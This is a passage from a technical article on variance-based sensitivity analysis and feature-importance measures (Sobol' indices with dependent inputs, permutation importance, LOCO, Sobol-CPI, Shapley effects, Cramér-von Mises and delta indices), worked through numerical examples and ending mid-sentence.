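Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the method with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, which leads to 13 equations in 13 unknowns. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that shortens the calculation. The formula applies to the commuter who can miss a connection, with delays of 0, 2, 4 and 10 minutes. Suppose the late train and the closed crossing now tend to occur on the same mornings. Each still occurs on half of all mornings, but on 80 per cent of mornings either both occur or neither does, a correlation of 0.6.

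The interaction is k/p on mornings when the two inputs agree and −k/p when they differ, where p is the probability of that combination. Averaging over the crossing weights each value by its probability, so the contributions are k and −k, which cancel. Adding the four delays, with a minus sign where the inputs differ, gives 0 − 2 − 4 + 10 = 4. The constant and the main effects drop out of this sum, which leaves k times the sum of the 1/p, or 25k, so k = 4/25 = 0.16.

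| Train | Crossing | Probability | Delay | Constant | Train f_1 | Crossing f_2 | Interaction f_12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on time | open | 0.4 | 0 | 4.6 | −3 | −2 | 0.4 |
| on time | closed | 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 | −3 | 2 | −1.6 |
| late | open | 0.1 | 4 | 4.6 | 3 | −2 | −1.6 |
| late | closed | 0.4 | 10 | 4.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |

The main effects are ±3 for the train and ±2 for the crossing, the same as with independent inputs. The conditional means are further apart, because the average delay is 0.4 minutes when the train is on time and 8.8 minutes when it is late, which is ±4.2 around the mean. The extra 1.2 is the part of the crossing's effect that the train predicts, calculated as the correlation of 0.6 times the crossing's main effect of 2. Each input's ordinary first-order index therefore includes part of the other's effect, so the indices, 0.85 for the train and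 0.69 for the crossing, add up to more than 1.

The next table gives each term's variance plus its covariance with the other main effect for three correlations, including one where the crossing is usually closed when the train is punctual.

| Correlation | Var(Y) | Train | Crossing | Interaction | Indices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 20.84 | 9 + 3.6 | 4 + 3.6 | 0.64 | 0.60, 0.36, 0.03 |
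| −0.8 | 3.76 | 9 − 4.8 | 4 − 4.8 | 0.36 | 1.12, −0.21, 0.10 |

In the last row, the crossing has a negative index and the train's is above 1. The crossing mostly adds its minutes on mornings when the train adds none, so it evens out the delays. A negative index means that a term's covariance with the other terms is negative and larger in size than its own variance, which is useful to know but is not a share of the output's variance. The index can also be zero for an input with a real effect. At a correlation of −2/3, the crossing's variance of 4 and its covariance of −4 cancel, although its main effect is still ±2. Analysts should therefore report the variance and covariance parts separately. Shapley effects avoid negative values by dividing the variance differently.

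For people who care more about the function than the dependence, Il Idrissi and colleagues also propose replacing the inputs with independent ones that have the same individual distributions, then computing ordinary Sobol' indices. The commuter's shares are then those in the first row of the table, whatever the correlation. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend the version with covariances when the dependence is inherent to the phenomenon being modelled.

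### An interaction that contains main effects

The decomposition is easy to get wrong, even in a small example. Chastaing and colleagues test their method on Y = X1 + X2 + X1X2, where the inputs are independent standard normals 20 per cent of the time and otherwise normals with variance 0.5 and covariance 0.4. They take f_1 = X1, f_2 = X2 and, for the interaction, X1X2 minus its mean, and report exact indices of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. Their estimates from 1,000 observations were 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17, a difference they attribute to estimation error in the interaction. Ordinary indices, estimated from the same kind of data, added up to 1.7.

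But X1X2 is not a pure interaction here. When X1 and X2 are positively correlated, their product tends to be large when X1² is large, so it is correlated with a function of X1 alone. Hierarchical orthogonality does not allow this for an interaction term. Moving the part of X1X2 that X1² and X2² predict into the main effects gives indices of about 0.415, 0.415 and 0.17, so the estimates were right and the "exact" values were wrong.

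### Computing it

For a long time the generalised decomposition was mostly a theoretical tool. Chastaing and colleagues compute it for a pair of dependent inputs by repeated regression. They guess f_2, regress Y − f_2 on X1 to get f_1, regress Y − f_1 on X2 to get a better f_2, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. For the sum of two normal inputs with correlation r, each round multiplies the error by r², so with r = 0.9 it takes 22 rounds to reduce the error to 1 per cent. They treat only models whose inputs form pairs that are independent of each other.

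The formula with k/p extends to any number of yes-or-no inputs. Ferrere and colleagues turn the decomposition into a least-squares fit, with one coefficient for each set of inputs. There are usually too many sets to fit, so they keep only main effects and, for some datasets, pairs. They tested this on tree-based models and neural networks, using six datasets with 13 to 233 inputs. The fits took between 0.02 seconds and about two minutes on a laptop and reproduced between 66 and 100 per cent of the variance of the model's output. The lowest figure came from a protein dataset with 80 inputs, where the rest of the variance lay outside the main effects and pairs.

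Ferrere and colleagues' formula needs every combination of inputs to have a positive probability. Real data often fail this, for example when a category such as colour is coded as several yes-or-no inputs of which exactly one is "yes". The decomposition is then not unique, and they add a penalty that selects one solution, so the result partly depends on the penalty. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) handles inputs with more than two categories. It attributes the non-uniqueness to the gaps in the data, which would affect any method of this kind. Its exact algorithm also requires solving a linear system as large as the grid of all combinations.

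For continuous inputs, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. For each set u of inputs, they divide products of polynomials in those inputs by the inputs' joint density. They prove that each term f_u is a weighted sum of the resulting functions for u, so only the weights need to be estimated. The inputs must lie in a bounded box, and their density must never come close to zero inside it. On six datasets with 8 to 81 inputs, they reproduced at least 85 per cent of the variance of every model they report, using only main effects and at most pairwise interactions. They have not yet analysed how fast the estimates approach the true terms.

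A model can reproduce a high percentage of the variance and still split it wrongly between correlated inputs. If Y = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are normals with r = 0.9, the function 2X1 reproduces 95 per cent of the variance of Y but gives X2 no effect at all. Ferrere and colleagues check hierarchical orthogonality and find only small violations, but checking this condition can't distinguish X1 + X2 from 2X1, since neither has an interaction.

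Tree ensembles, which add up the predictions of many decision trees, are an easier case. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, uses the fact that each tree is constant within the cells of a grid formed by its own split points. Hierarchical orthogonality then only has to hold on average in each cell, and a data sample is enough to check this. He proves that the estimates converge even when the input distribution is unknown. The conditions hold exactly for each tree but only approximately for the whole ensemble.

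For neural networks, *NObSP* (2026) uses oblique projections to extract main effects and leaves all interactions in a single remainder. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes computing the decomposition in practice as a difficult and open problem, with TreeHFD as a workaround. None of these methods yet gives the full set of terms for a network with thousands of strongly correlated inputs, such as neighbouring pixels.

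## How do they compare with permutation importance, retraining and Shapley values?

The best-known measures of input importance in machine learning are closely related to Sobol' indices. Permutation importance is the rise in a model's prediction error after shuffling one input's column in the data. LOCO (leave one covariate out) is the rise in error after retraining the model without the input. With independent inputs and a well-fitted model, both recover the total-order index. Shapley effects, which divide the variance by a rule from game theory, lie between the first-order and total-order indices. These relationships generally fail when inputs are correlated.

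### Shuffling a column

Prediction error compares the model's output with a measured outcome. Suppose the outcome is Y + ε, where Y = f(X) is the model's output and ε is noise with mean zero that is independent of the inputs. The model is then "well fitted", meaning that it predicts the mean outcome for every combination of inputs, and its mean squared error is E[ε²].

Shuffling gives each row the value of X_i from a random row, which amounts to an independent redraw. The model's output changes from Y to Y″, and the squared error becomes

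E[(Y + ε − Y″)²] = E[(Y − Y″)²] + E[ε²]

The noise has mean zero and is independent of both outputs, so the cross term disappears. The rise in error is E[(Y − Y″)²], which is also the error from fixing an input at a random value. With independent inputs, therefore,

permutation importance of X_i = 2 S_Ti Var(Y)

For the commuter who can miss a connection, the variance is 14 and the total-order indices are 10/14 for the train and 5/14 for the crossing. Shuffling the train raises the squared error by 20, and shuffling the crossing raises it by 10.

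The factor of 2 depends on the software, so two analysts with the same data and the same forest could report importances that differ by that factor. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, compared the versions of permutation importance in widely used packages for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In scikit-learn, the whole forest predicts from one shuffled column, and the result tends to 2 S_Ti Var(Y). One option in the package randomForestSRC shuffles separately for each tree and then averages the trees' predictions. This averages over many redraws of X_i, so the result tends to S_Ti Var(Y).

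### Retraining without the input

LOCO gives S_Ti Var(Y) without the factor of 2, even when the inputs are dependent. The best approximation to Y without X_i has a mean squared error of E[Var(Y | X_~i)], the numerator of the total-order index. Noise adds E[ε²] to the errors of the models with and without X_i, so it cancels when LOCO subtracts one error from the other. Statisticians call the result the unnormalised total index because it isn't divided by Var(Y). For the commuter, the best prediction without the train is 2 minutes when the crossing is open and 6 when it is closed. The mean squared error is 10, half the permutation importance.

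R² is the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. When a model is retrained without an input, the fall in R² equals the rise in mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome, including noise. The change in R² after dropping a variable from a regression therefore estimates that variable's total-order index.

LOCO's practical drawbacks are that it needs a new model for every input and that it subtracts the errors of two separately trained models, each with its own estimation error. For example, in a linear regression with 20 normal inputs, noise of variance 1 and 50 training cases, dropping a useless input leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate, so the smaller model predicts slightly better. LOCO then gives the useless input an average score of −0.056, when the true value is 0.

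### Shuffling when inputs are correlated

Shuffling redraws X_i from its marginal distribution, ignoring the other inputs. Given the other inputs, Y and Y″ are still independent, but their distributions can now differ. The mean squared difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference of their means. Averaging over the other inputs gives the three parts that Bénard and colleagues derive:

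permutation importance = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] + E[Var(Y″ | X_~i)] + E[(E[Y | X_~i] − E[Y″ | X_~i])²]

The first part is the unnormalised total index. The second is the same quantity computed with X_i resampled from its marginal distribution, and it can be large even when the other inputs nearly determine X_i. The third measures how far shuffling shifts the model's average output. It is zero when the inputs are independent, and Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for it.

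For the sum of two standard normal inputs with correlation r, the three parts of permutation importance are 1 − r², 1 and r², which add up to 2 whatever r is. The total index is the first part, so at r = 0.9 it accounts for only 0.19 of the 2. Permutation importance is still sensible here because it reflects each input's coefficient. Bénard and colleagues show that this is true of additive models in general, and they consider permutation importance suitable for ranking inputs for a human reader.

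Interactions make the result much harder to defend. Bénard and colleagues use five normal inputs and the function

Y = 1.5 X1X2 if X3 > 0, and X4X5 otherwise

X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, X4 and X5 have a correlation of 0.6, and X3 is independent of the rest. The formula above gives 0.21, 1.13 and 2.73 for the three parts for X1, so the part without an interpretation is two thirds of the total.

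Bénard and colleagues propose the Sobol-MDA, which estimates the total index from a forest without growing a new one. MDA stands for "mean decrease accuracy", the usual term for permutation importance in work on forests. A decision tree sorts each case into a leaf by a series of splits, such as whether X3 is above 0, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf. To leave out X_i, the algorithm sends a case down both branches wherever a split uses X_i, so the case reaches several leaves. It then averages the outcomes of the training cases that reach all the same leaves. This imitates a tree grown without X_i. The rise in error, divided by the variance of the outcome, estimates S_Ti.

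Each forest had 300 trees and was trained on 3,000 cases, with noise making up 10 per cent of the outcome's variance. Every figure in the table is a share of the outcome's variance, and the permutation importances are halved to make them comparable.

| Input | Exact total-order index | Shuffling, with unlimited data | Shuffling, in the forests | Sobol-MDA | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
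| X3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| X4 and X5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With unlimited data, shuffling ranks X1 and X2 first, although removing either one would harm a model least. The Sobol-MDA and retraining both give the right order on average. However, the retraining scores for the last four inputs had a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs, compared with 0.01 for the Sobol-MDA. The retraining figure was about as large as the scores themselves, so a single retraining run could easily get the order wrong.

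A second test had 200 inputs in five independent groups of 40, with correlations of 0.8 inside each group. Only one input per group affected the outcome. With 1,000 cases, the Sobol-MDA ranked exactly those five inputs at the top in 90 per cent of runs. The randomForestSRC version of shuffling did so in 33 per cent, and retraining and the original version of shuffling never did. Retraining did badly because the version tested, by Williamson and colleagues, splits the data several times, which makes its estimates noisy. Shuffling did badly, although it should work on this additive function, because with 1,000 cases the forests also relied on inputs that were merely correlated with the strongest one.

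The Sobol-MDA ranked the inputs correctly here, but its estimates were far too low. For normal inputs, the exact total-order indices can be calculated from the correlations, and they are 0.092 for the strongest input and 0.023 for each of the other four. Bénard and colleagues report estimates of 0.035 for the strongest input and between 0.002 and 0.005 for the others. These values would have badly misled an analyst who wanted to know how much each input added to the model's accuracy.

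One test of the Sobol-MDA compared ways of pruning random forests on two real datasets, one about ozone and one about HIV, by repeatedly dropping the least important input and refitting the forest. Forests pruned by the Sobol-MDA predicted better than forests pruned by shuffling or by the retraining method.

### Sobol-CPI

The Sobol-MDA works only for forests. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, give a method for any model, Sobol-CPI, that starts from conditional permutation importance. This measure redraws X_i given the other inputs. Because nobody knows the conditional distribution, their sampler approximates it in three steps:

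1. Train a simple regression that predicts X_i from the other inputs.
2. Calculate the residual in each row, the actual X_i minus the prediction.
3. Replace X_i in each row by its prediction plus the residual of a random row.

This is valid if the residual is independent of the other inputs. Jointly normal inputs meet the condition exactly, but a binary input generally doesn't, because its possible residuals depend on the prediction. Inputs are often related to each other in simpler ways than they are to the outcome, so a quick linear regression may be enough for step 1, while LOCO would have to retrain a large model for every input.

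Sobol-CPI draws n replacement values for each row, runs the original model on each, and averages the outputs to approximate E[Y | X_~i]. An average of n draws has a variance of its own, 1/n of the conditional variance. The rise in squared error is therefore

(1 + 1/n) S_Ti Var(Y)

and multiplying it by n/(n + 1) removes the bias. With a single draw the factor is 1/2, so ordinary conditional permutation importance is twice the unnormalised total index. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that a theorem published in 2021 by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou had overlooked this factor.

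If an input adds nothing to what the others provide, its score tends to zero when either the model or the sampler is accurate. A model that doesn't use the input gives the same output whatever value replaces it. An accurate sampler produces rows with the same distribution as the real ones, so even a poor model makes the same average error on them. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this property double robustness. LOCO lacks it because its two models must both be accurate or have errors that cancel.

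In a linear model with normal inputs, the two errors in Sobol-CPI multiply, so its bias for a useless input shrinks like 1/N² with the number of training cases N, while LOCO's shrinks like 1/N. The average scores of the useless input in the regression with 20 inputs are as follows.

| Training cases | LOCO | Sobol-CPI, one draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | −0.056 | 0.022 |
| 500 | −0.0022 | 0.00008 |

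Their main simulation used a function similar to the one Bénard and colleagues used, with 50 normal inputs. Neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation faded with distance. The exact unnormalised total index of the first input was 0.32, and LOCO and every version of Sobol-CPI approached it as the amount of data grew. For inputs that didn't matter, LOCO's scores varied much more from run to run than Sobol-CPI's. Increasing the number of draws in Sobol-CPI from 1 to 100 gave slightly better values for the inputs that mattered and slightly worse ones for the rest.

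An analyst selecting variables also needs a test that rarely selects useless ones. In a linear simulation with 100 inputs, a quarter of them useful, Sobol-CPI with one draw found more of the useful inputs than any other method. All the methods except a data-splitting version of LOCO kept the rate of false selections at the intended 5 per cent. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also added an artificial input to a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each. This input was a noisy function of the real ones, and its true importance was zero. Sobol-CPI gave it almost no importance at any level of correlation. Combined with a Wilcoxon test, which compares each case's error before and after the redraw, Sobol-CPI also selected some of the real measurements, while a more conservative correction selected none.

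The simulations favour the sampler because their inputs were normal, exactly as it assumes. The real data are better evidence, and there plain shuffling also gave the artificial input very little importance, except with neural networks at high correlations. Recognising a useless input often depends mostly on having a good model.

### Shapley effects

A Shapley value is one player's share of a team's winnings. It is the average increase in winnings that the player brings on joining the team, taken over all orders in which the players could join. In 2014 Owen proposed applying this to variance, with the inputs as players and Var(E[Y | X_u]), the variance that a group u of inputs explains together, as that group's winnings. Each input's share is called its Shapley effect.

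With independent inputs there is a short formula. The variance that a group explains is the sum of the variances V_w of all the ANOVA terms w inside the group. A term's variance therefore enters at the moment the last of its inputs joins. In a random order each of the |w| inputs is equally likely to be last, so on average each receives V_w / |w|:

Shapley effect of X_i = (the sum of V_w / |w| over every set w that contains i) / Var(Y)

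The Shapley effect includes the main effect in full and at most half of each interaction, so it lies between the first-order index and the midpoint of the first-order and total-order indices. If no interaction involves more than two inputs, it equals that midpoint, and an analyst who already has both indices can get it by averaging them.

The Ishigami function has one interaction, between X1 and X3, with a share of 0.244.

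| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total-order index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 0.314 | 0.436 | 0.558 |
| X2 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.244 |

The Shapley effects add up to 1, which makes them easy to present. But the Shapley effect for X1 differs from both the variance removed by learning X1 (31 per cent) and the error of the best approximation without it (56 per cent). An analyst deciding what to measure or what to fix still needs the other two columns.

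Shapley effects are most useful when inputs are correlated, the case Owen and Prieur treated in 2017. Adding an input to a group can't reduce the variance that the group explains, so the shares are never negative, and they still add up to 1. With two inputs, an input adds its first-order index if it joins first and its total-order index if it joins second, so its Shapley effect is the midpoint of the two, even under correlation. For the sum of two normals with r = 0.9, each input gets (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5. For the commuter whose crossing is usually closed when the train is punctual (a correlation of −0.8), the crossing's covariance-based index was negative, but the Shapley effects are 0.74 for the train and 0.26 for the crossing.

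The drawback is that an input can get credit without affecting the output. This happens in the earlier example, where Y = X1 and X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1.

| Measure | X1 | X2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-order index | 1 | 0.81 |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Total-order index | 0.19 | 0 |
| Permutation importance / 2 Var(Y) | 1 | 0 |

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) show the same thing in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, in an experiment with a correlation of 0.6 where the unused input got a clearly positive score in 100 repetitions with 10,000 cases each. They argue that this leads to false scientific discoveries, for example when a researcher concludes that a gene affects a disease because it is correlated with one that does. They also cite Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection that a Shapley value has no tangible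 meaning because it averages over many different comparisons. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, describe the Shapley value as a weighted average of LOCO scores over all possible smaller models.

Shapley effects also depend on which inputs the analyst includes. If a dataset contains k identical copies of the only input that matters, each copy gets a Shapley effect of 1/k, so adding copies can lower an important quantity's rank. Shapley effects also take a lot of computation, because calculating them for d inputs generally involves 2^d groups of inputs.

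### SHAP values are a different quantity

SHAP values, a popular tool for explaining single predictions, also use the Shapley rule but define the value of a group of inputs differently. For a case x, the value of group u is E[Y | X_u = x_u], the expected output given that case's values for the group. (Many implementations resample the other inputs from their marginals instead.) SHAP values have the units of the output, can be negative, and add up to the prediction for x minus the mean prediction.

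On a morning when the train is late and the crossing is closed, the commuter's delay is 10 minutes, 6 above the mean. With independent delays, the main effects are 3 minutes for the train and 2 for the crossing, and the interaction is 1. Each SHAP value is the main effect plus half the interaction, which gives 3.5 minutes for the train and 2.5 for the crossing. On a morning with no delays, the SHAP values are −2.5 and −1.5. Averaging the squared SHAP values doesn't give the Shapley effects. For the train, the average is 9.25, while the Shapley effect times the variance is 9.5, because halving the interaction before squaring it leaves only a quarter of its variance and the Shapley effect includes half.

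### Two choices behind every measure

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show that many measures differ in only two choices once the analyst has decided whether to explain a single prediction, the variance of the output, or the model's prediction error.

The analyst chooses how to treat inputs that are absent from a group and how to share out interactions. Absent inputs can be set to a fixed baseline, drawn from their marginal distribution, or drawn from their distribution given the inputs that are present. A "pure" effect leaves interactions out, a "partial" effect splits them among the inputs involved, and a "full" effect gives each input the whole of every interaction it takes part in.

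| Measure | What it explains | Absent inputs | Interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order index | Variance | Conditional | Left out |
| Shapley effect | Variance | Conditional | Split equally |
| Total-order index | Variance | Conditional | Counted in full |
| Permutation importance | Prediction error | Marginal | Counted in full |
| Conditional permutation importance | Prediction error | Conditional | Counted in full |
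| SAGE | Prediction error | Conditional in theory, marginal in practice | Split equally |
| SHAP | One prediction | Any of the three | Split equally |
| Occlusion | One prediction | Baseline | Counted in full |

SAGE is a Shapley value for prediction error. Occlusion covers one input, such as a patch of an image, to see how the prediction changes. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) is similar to conditional permutation importance.

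Variance and prediction error are more closely related than the table suggests. Under squared error with a well-fitted model, the error of the best prediction from a group of inputs u is the outcome's variance minus Var(E[Y | X_u]). The two quantities differ only by a constant and a sign, so every measure based on differences between groups is the same for both. This holds when absent inputs are treated conditionally, but not when they are treated marginally and the inputs are correlated.

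Fumagalli and colleagues analysed the output variance of a tree-based model of California house prices, using marginal treatment. Median income had almost no pure effect but a large full effect, mostly through interactions with latitude and longitude. The pure interaction of latitude and longitude was negative, which is possible because these effects also include covariances between terms when inputs are correlated.

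### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Suppose the inputs X1 and X2 are independent standard normals and the outcome is X1 plus noise, but a badly trained model returns X1 + 0.5 X2. The model's total-order index for X2 is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. But shuffling X2 in new data doesn't change the average error, because the 0.5 X2 term adds the same amount of error on average before and after the shuffle. LOCO also gives zero, with enough data and a better training run.

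The right index depends on the question. A bank's auditor who wants to know what a deployed model responds to should compute Sobol' indices from the model's outputs, without using the outcomes. A biologist who wants to know which genes carry information about a disease should estimate the indices of the true relationship, using the model only as a stand-in for it. Permutation importance on a poorly fitted model mixes the two. With independent inputs, it equals twice the covariance between the model's output and the true mean outcome, conditional on the other inputs and averaged over them. This is not the total index of either the model or the true relationship.

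Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that researchers should first choose a quantity that describes the data and then find a good way to estimate it. They list seven equivalent formulas for the unnormalised total index, including a conditional variance, a difference between the errors of two models, and half of conditional permutation importance. They say the literature has sorted these formulas into families and treated the families as impossible to compare. Christoph Molnar, for instance, has argued that conditional permutation explains the model at hand, while LOCO explains how the training algorithm reacts to a missing input. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept this for estimates from real, imperfect models, but both methods approach the same number as the models improve.

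### Should the total index decide which variables to keep?

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that any measure of importance should, at minimum, give an input a score of zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. The total index meets this requirement if the noise is additive and independent of the inputs, and no input is an exact function of the others. First-order indices and Shapley effects fail it, as the example with Y = X1 shows. Statistical tests for this kind of conditional independence already exist, so researchers can select variables with a known rate of false discoveries instead of keeping an arbitrary top ten.

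Permutation importance also meets the requirement, contrary to the common view that shuffling detects only marginal associations. The ideal model doesn't use an input that adds nothing, so shuffling that input has no effect. If the model is good, permutation importance can therefore separate useful inputs from useless ones, but its size is still hard to interpret when inputs are correlated.

Du and colleagues accept the total index for selecting variables but object to using it to explain where a prediction comes from. Two identical inputs both score zero, however strongly the outcome depends on them. Both inputs also score zero if X1 is the square of X2, X2 is symmetric around zero, and the outcome depends only on X1, because X2 determines X1 and X1 already contains everything relevant to the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption, but cases close to these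 are common, for example among genes that are active together.

These examples show that even for selecting inputs, the total index is safe only for dropping one at a time. An analyst who dropped every input with a score near zero would drop both copies and lose all predictive power. Once one copy is dropped, the other's score rises to its full value, so Bénard and colleagues recompute the scores after each removal.

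For attribution, Du and colleagues propose transforming the inputs into independent variables, calculating total indices for those, and passing the results back to the original inputs according to how strongly each one varies with the transformed variables. Two identical inputs then both get the full variance that they explain, and Du and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean both are needed. The result depends on which transformation the analyst chooses. The method also credits inputs that the function doesn't use. For Y = X1, where X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, their formula for linear models gives X2 a share of 0.405, the same as its Shapley effect. Reyero Lobo and colleagues criticize an earlier version of the method for this because it leads to false discoveries, while Du and colleagues intend it because X2 carries most of the signal in X1.

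## When is variance the wrong thing to divide?

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so Sobol' indices suit an analyst who cares about squared errors in the output's own units. They can mislead for other purposes. A few extreme outputs can account for most of the variance, and taking the logarithm of the output can change every share. Alternative measures compare whole distributions or focus on one threshold or quantile, but most lack some of the properties that make variance shares easy to interpret.

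### One output in ten thousand

Suppose X1 and X2 are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and Y = X1 + 100 when X2 is above 0.9999 and Y = X1 otherwise. X1 has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. The jump is 100 with probability 0.0001, so its variance is 100² × 0.0001 × 0.9999 = 0.9999. X2 therefore accounts for 92 per cent of the variance, although it changes only one output in ten thousand. Its share would be 11 per cent with a jump of 10 and 99.9 per cent with a jump of 1,000.

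Variance squares deviations, so one deviation of 100 counts as much as ten thousand deviations of 1. If Y is the yearly repair bill for a dam and the jump is a collapse, an engineer may well accept that weighting, and 92 per cent is then the right answer. If Y is the time a web page takes to load and the jump is a rare server crash, the input that matters to someone asking why pages usually load slowly is X1, which alone determines 9,999 outputs in 10,000.

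Even an analyst who wants to measure X2's 92 per cent share of the variance may miss it. Pick-freeze with 1,000 rows draws 2,000 values of X2, and there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them exceeds 0.9999. If none does, the estimated index of X2 is exactly 0, and nothing in the results reveals the error.

Gamboa, Klein and Lagnoux (2015), in *Sensitivity analysis based on Cramér von Mises distance*, use a model that adds a rare jump to a continuous input to argue against variance. They choose the continuous input's spread so that both inputs have the same variance. Each input then has a Sobol' index of 0.5, however rare the jump is, though they find it intuitive that the continuous input matters more. Their objection is fair if the question is about typical outputs, but the equal shares are correct for squared error.

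### Rescaling the output

Let Y = exp(X1 + X2), where the inputs are independent standard normals. The mean of exp(X1) is √e and the mean of its square is e², so Var(Y) = e⁴ − e². Given X1, the mean of Y is √e exp(X1), which has variance e³ − e². Dividing gives

S_1 = (e³ − e²)/(e⁴ − e²) = 1/(e + 1) = 0.27

With only two inputs, S_T1 = 1 − S_2 = 0.73. The logarithm of Y is X1 + X2, for which the first-order and total-order indices of each input are 0.5. The interaction accounts for 0.46 of the variance of Y and none of the variance of log Y.

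Both answers are correct. Raising X1 by 1 always multiplies Y by e, so the inputs don't interact on the log scale. On the original scale they do, because the same change adds much more to Y when X2 is high. The log scale is better if being wrong by a factor of two is equally bad at every level, as it may be for a concentration that spans several orders of magnitude. The original scale is better for money. The choice of scale also matters for a classifier, because softmax, which turns its scores into probabilities, rescales the output.

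Analysts often take logarithms for a different reason, to help the estimates converge. Plischke (2013), in *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, shows the problem with this using Y = exp(X1 + 2X2). On the original scale, the exact first-order indices are 0.012 and 0.364, but the estimates failed to converge. After a logarithm they converged, but to the indices of X1 + 2X2, which are 0.2 and 0.8. There is no general way to convert these into the indices of Y. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, conclude that a transformation is fully useful only with measures that it leaves unchanged.

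### Cramér-von Mises indices

One such measure starts from a yes-or-no question: is Y at most t? The answer is a variable that is 0 or 1, and it has ordinary Sobol' indices. If F(t) is the probability that Y is at most t, its variance is F(t)(1 − F(t)). The Cramér-von Mises index averages the numerator and the denominator over many thresholds t, drawn from the distribution of Y itself:

CvM_i = E_t[Var(P(Y ≤ t | X_i))] / E_t[F(t)(1 − F(t))]

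This index depends only on the order of the outputs, so it is the same for Y and log Y, and it can be used even when the variance of Y is infinite. In the rare-event example, it is 0.9997 for X1 and 0.0002 for X2. For exp(X1 + 2X2), Gamboa and colleagues derive exact values of 0.11 and 0.57, respectively. With a sample size of 10,000, they estimated the index for X2 as 0.56, with a confidence interval of about ±0.02. Their estimate of the ordinary Sobol' index for X2 was 0.26, with an interval from −1.3 to 1.8, while the exact value is 0.364.

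The index does not depend on how large the outputs are. A jump of 100 and a jump of a million both get 0.0002, so the index would be a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing the event.

With independent inputs, Cramér-von Mises shares still add up to 1, but a positive interaction share no longer shows that the inputs' effects on the output fail to add. The commuter's delays are 0, 2, 4 and 10 minutes with the missed connection and 0, 2, 4 and 6 without it. The shares depend only on the order of the delays, so they are the same in both cases: 0.6 for the train, 0.2 for the crossing and 0.2 for their interaction. The second set has an interaction share even though each delay is the sum of two waits, because the shares are based on whether the delay exceeds each threshold. For example, the delay exceeds 4 minutes only when the train and the crossing both cause a wait, so whether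 it does isn't a sum of their separate effects.

### Borgonovo's delta

Borgonovo (2012), in *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*, compares probability densities, the curves that show how likely each output value is. Write f_Y for the density of Y and f_{Y|Xi} for its density once X_i is known. Delta is half the average area between the two curves:

δ_i = ½ E[∫ |f_Y(y) − f_{Y|Xi}(y)| dy]

Delta lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if Y is independent of X_i. It is also defined for correlated inputs. Plischke shows that the half-area equals the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs, which is why rescaling Y does not change delta.

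The Cramér-von Mises index ignores the size of the delays, and delta ignores their order as well. Learning that the train is on time lowers the probability of a 4- or 10-minute delay from 0.5 to 0, and learning that the crossing is open does the same for a 2- or 10-minute delay. Neither fact changes the probability of any set of delays by more than 0.5, so both inputs have a delta of 0.5. But the train matters much more to a commuter who cares about the length of the delay.

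Delta can't be split into additive parts. Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, notes that subtracting the deltas of two inputs from their joint delta doesn't isolate the interaction. For the commuter, knowing both inputs lowers the probability of the other three delays from 0.75 to 0, so the joint delta is 0.75 and the "interaction" is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25. Borgonovo instead shows that the joint delta lies between δ_i and δ_i plus a term for the shift that X_j adds once X_i is known.

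Estimating delta usually requires estimating densities, which is hard for outputs with long tails. Plischke's density estimates failed for the output exp(X1 + 2X2) but worked for its logarithm. Delta is the same on both scales, so the estimate from the logarithm also applies to the original output.

### Kernel measures

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−(y − y′)²/2σ²). It is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether runs with similar values of X_i also tend to have similar outputs. If (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) are two independent runs, with kernel k for the input and l for the output, then

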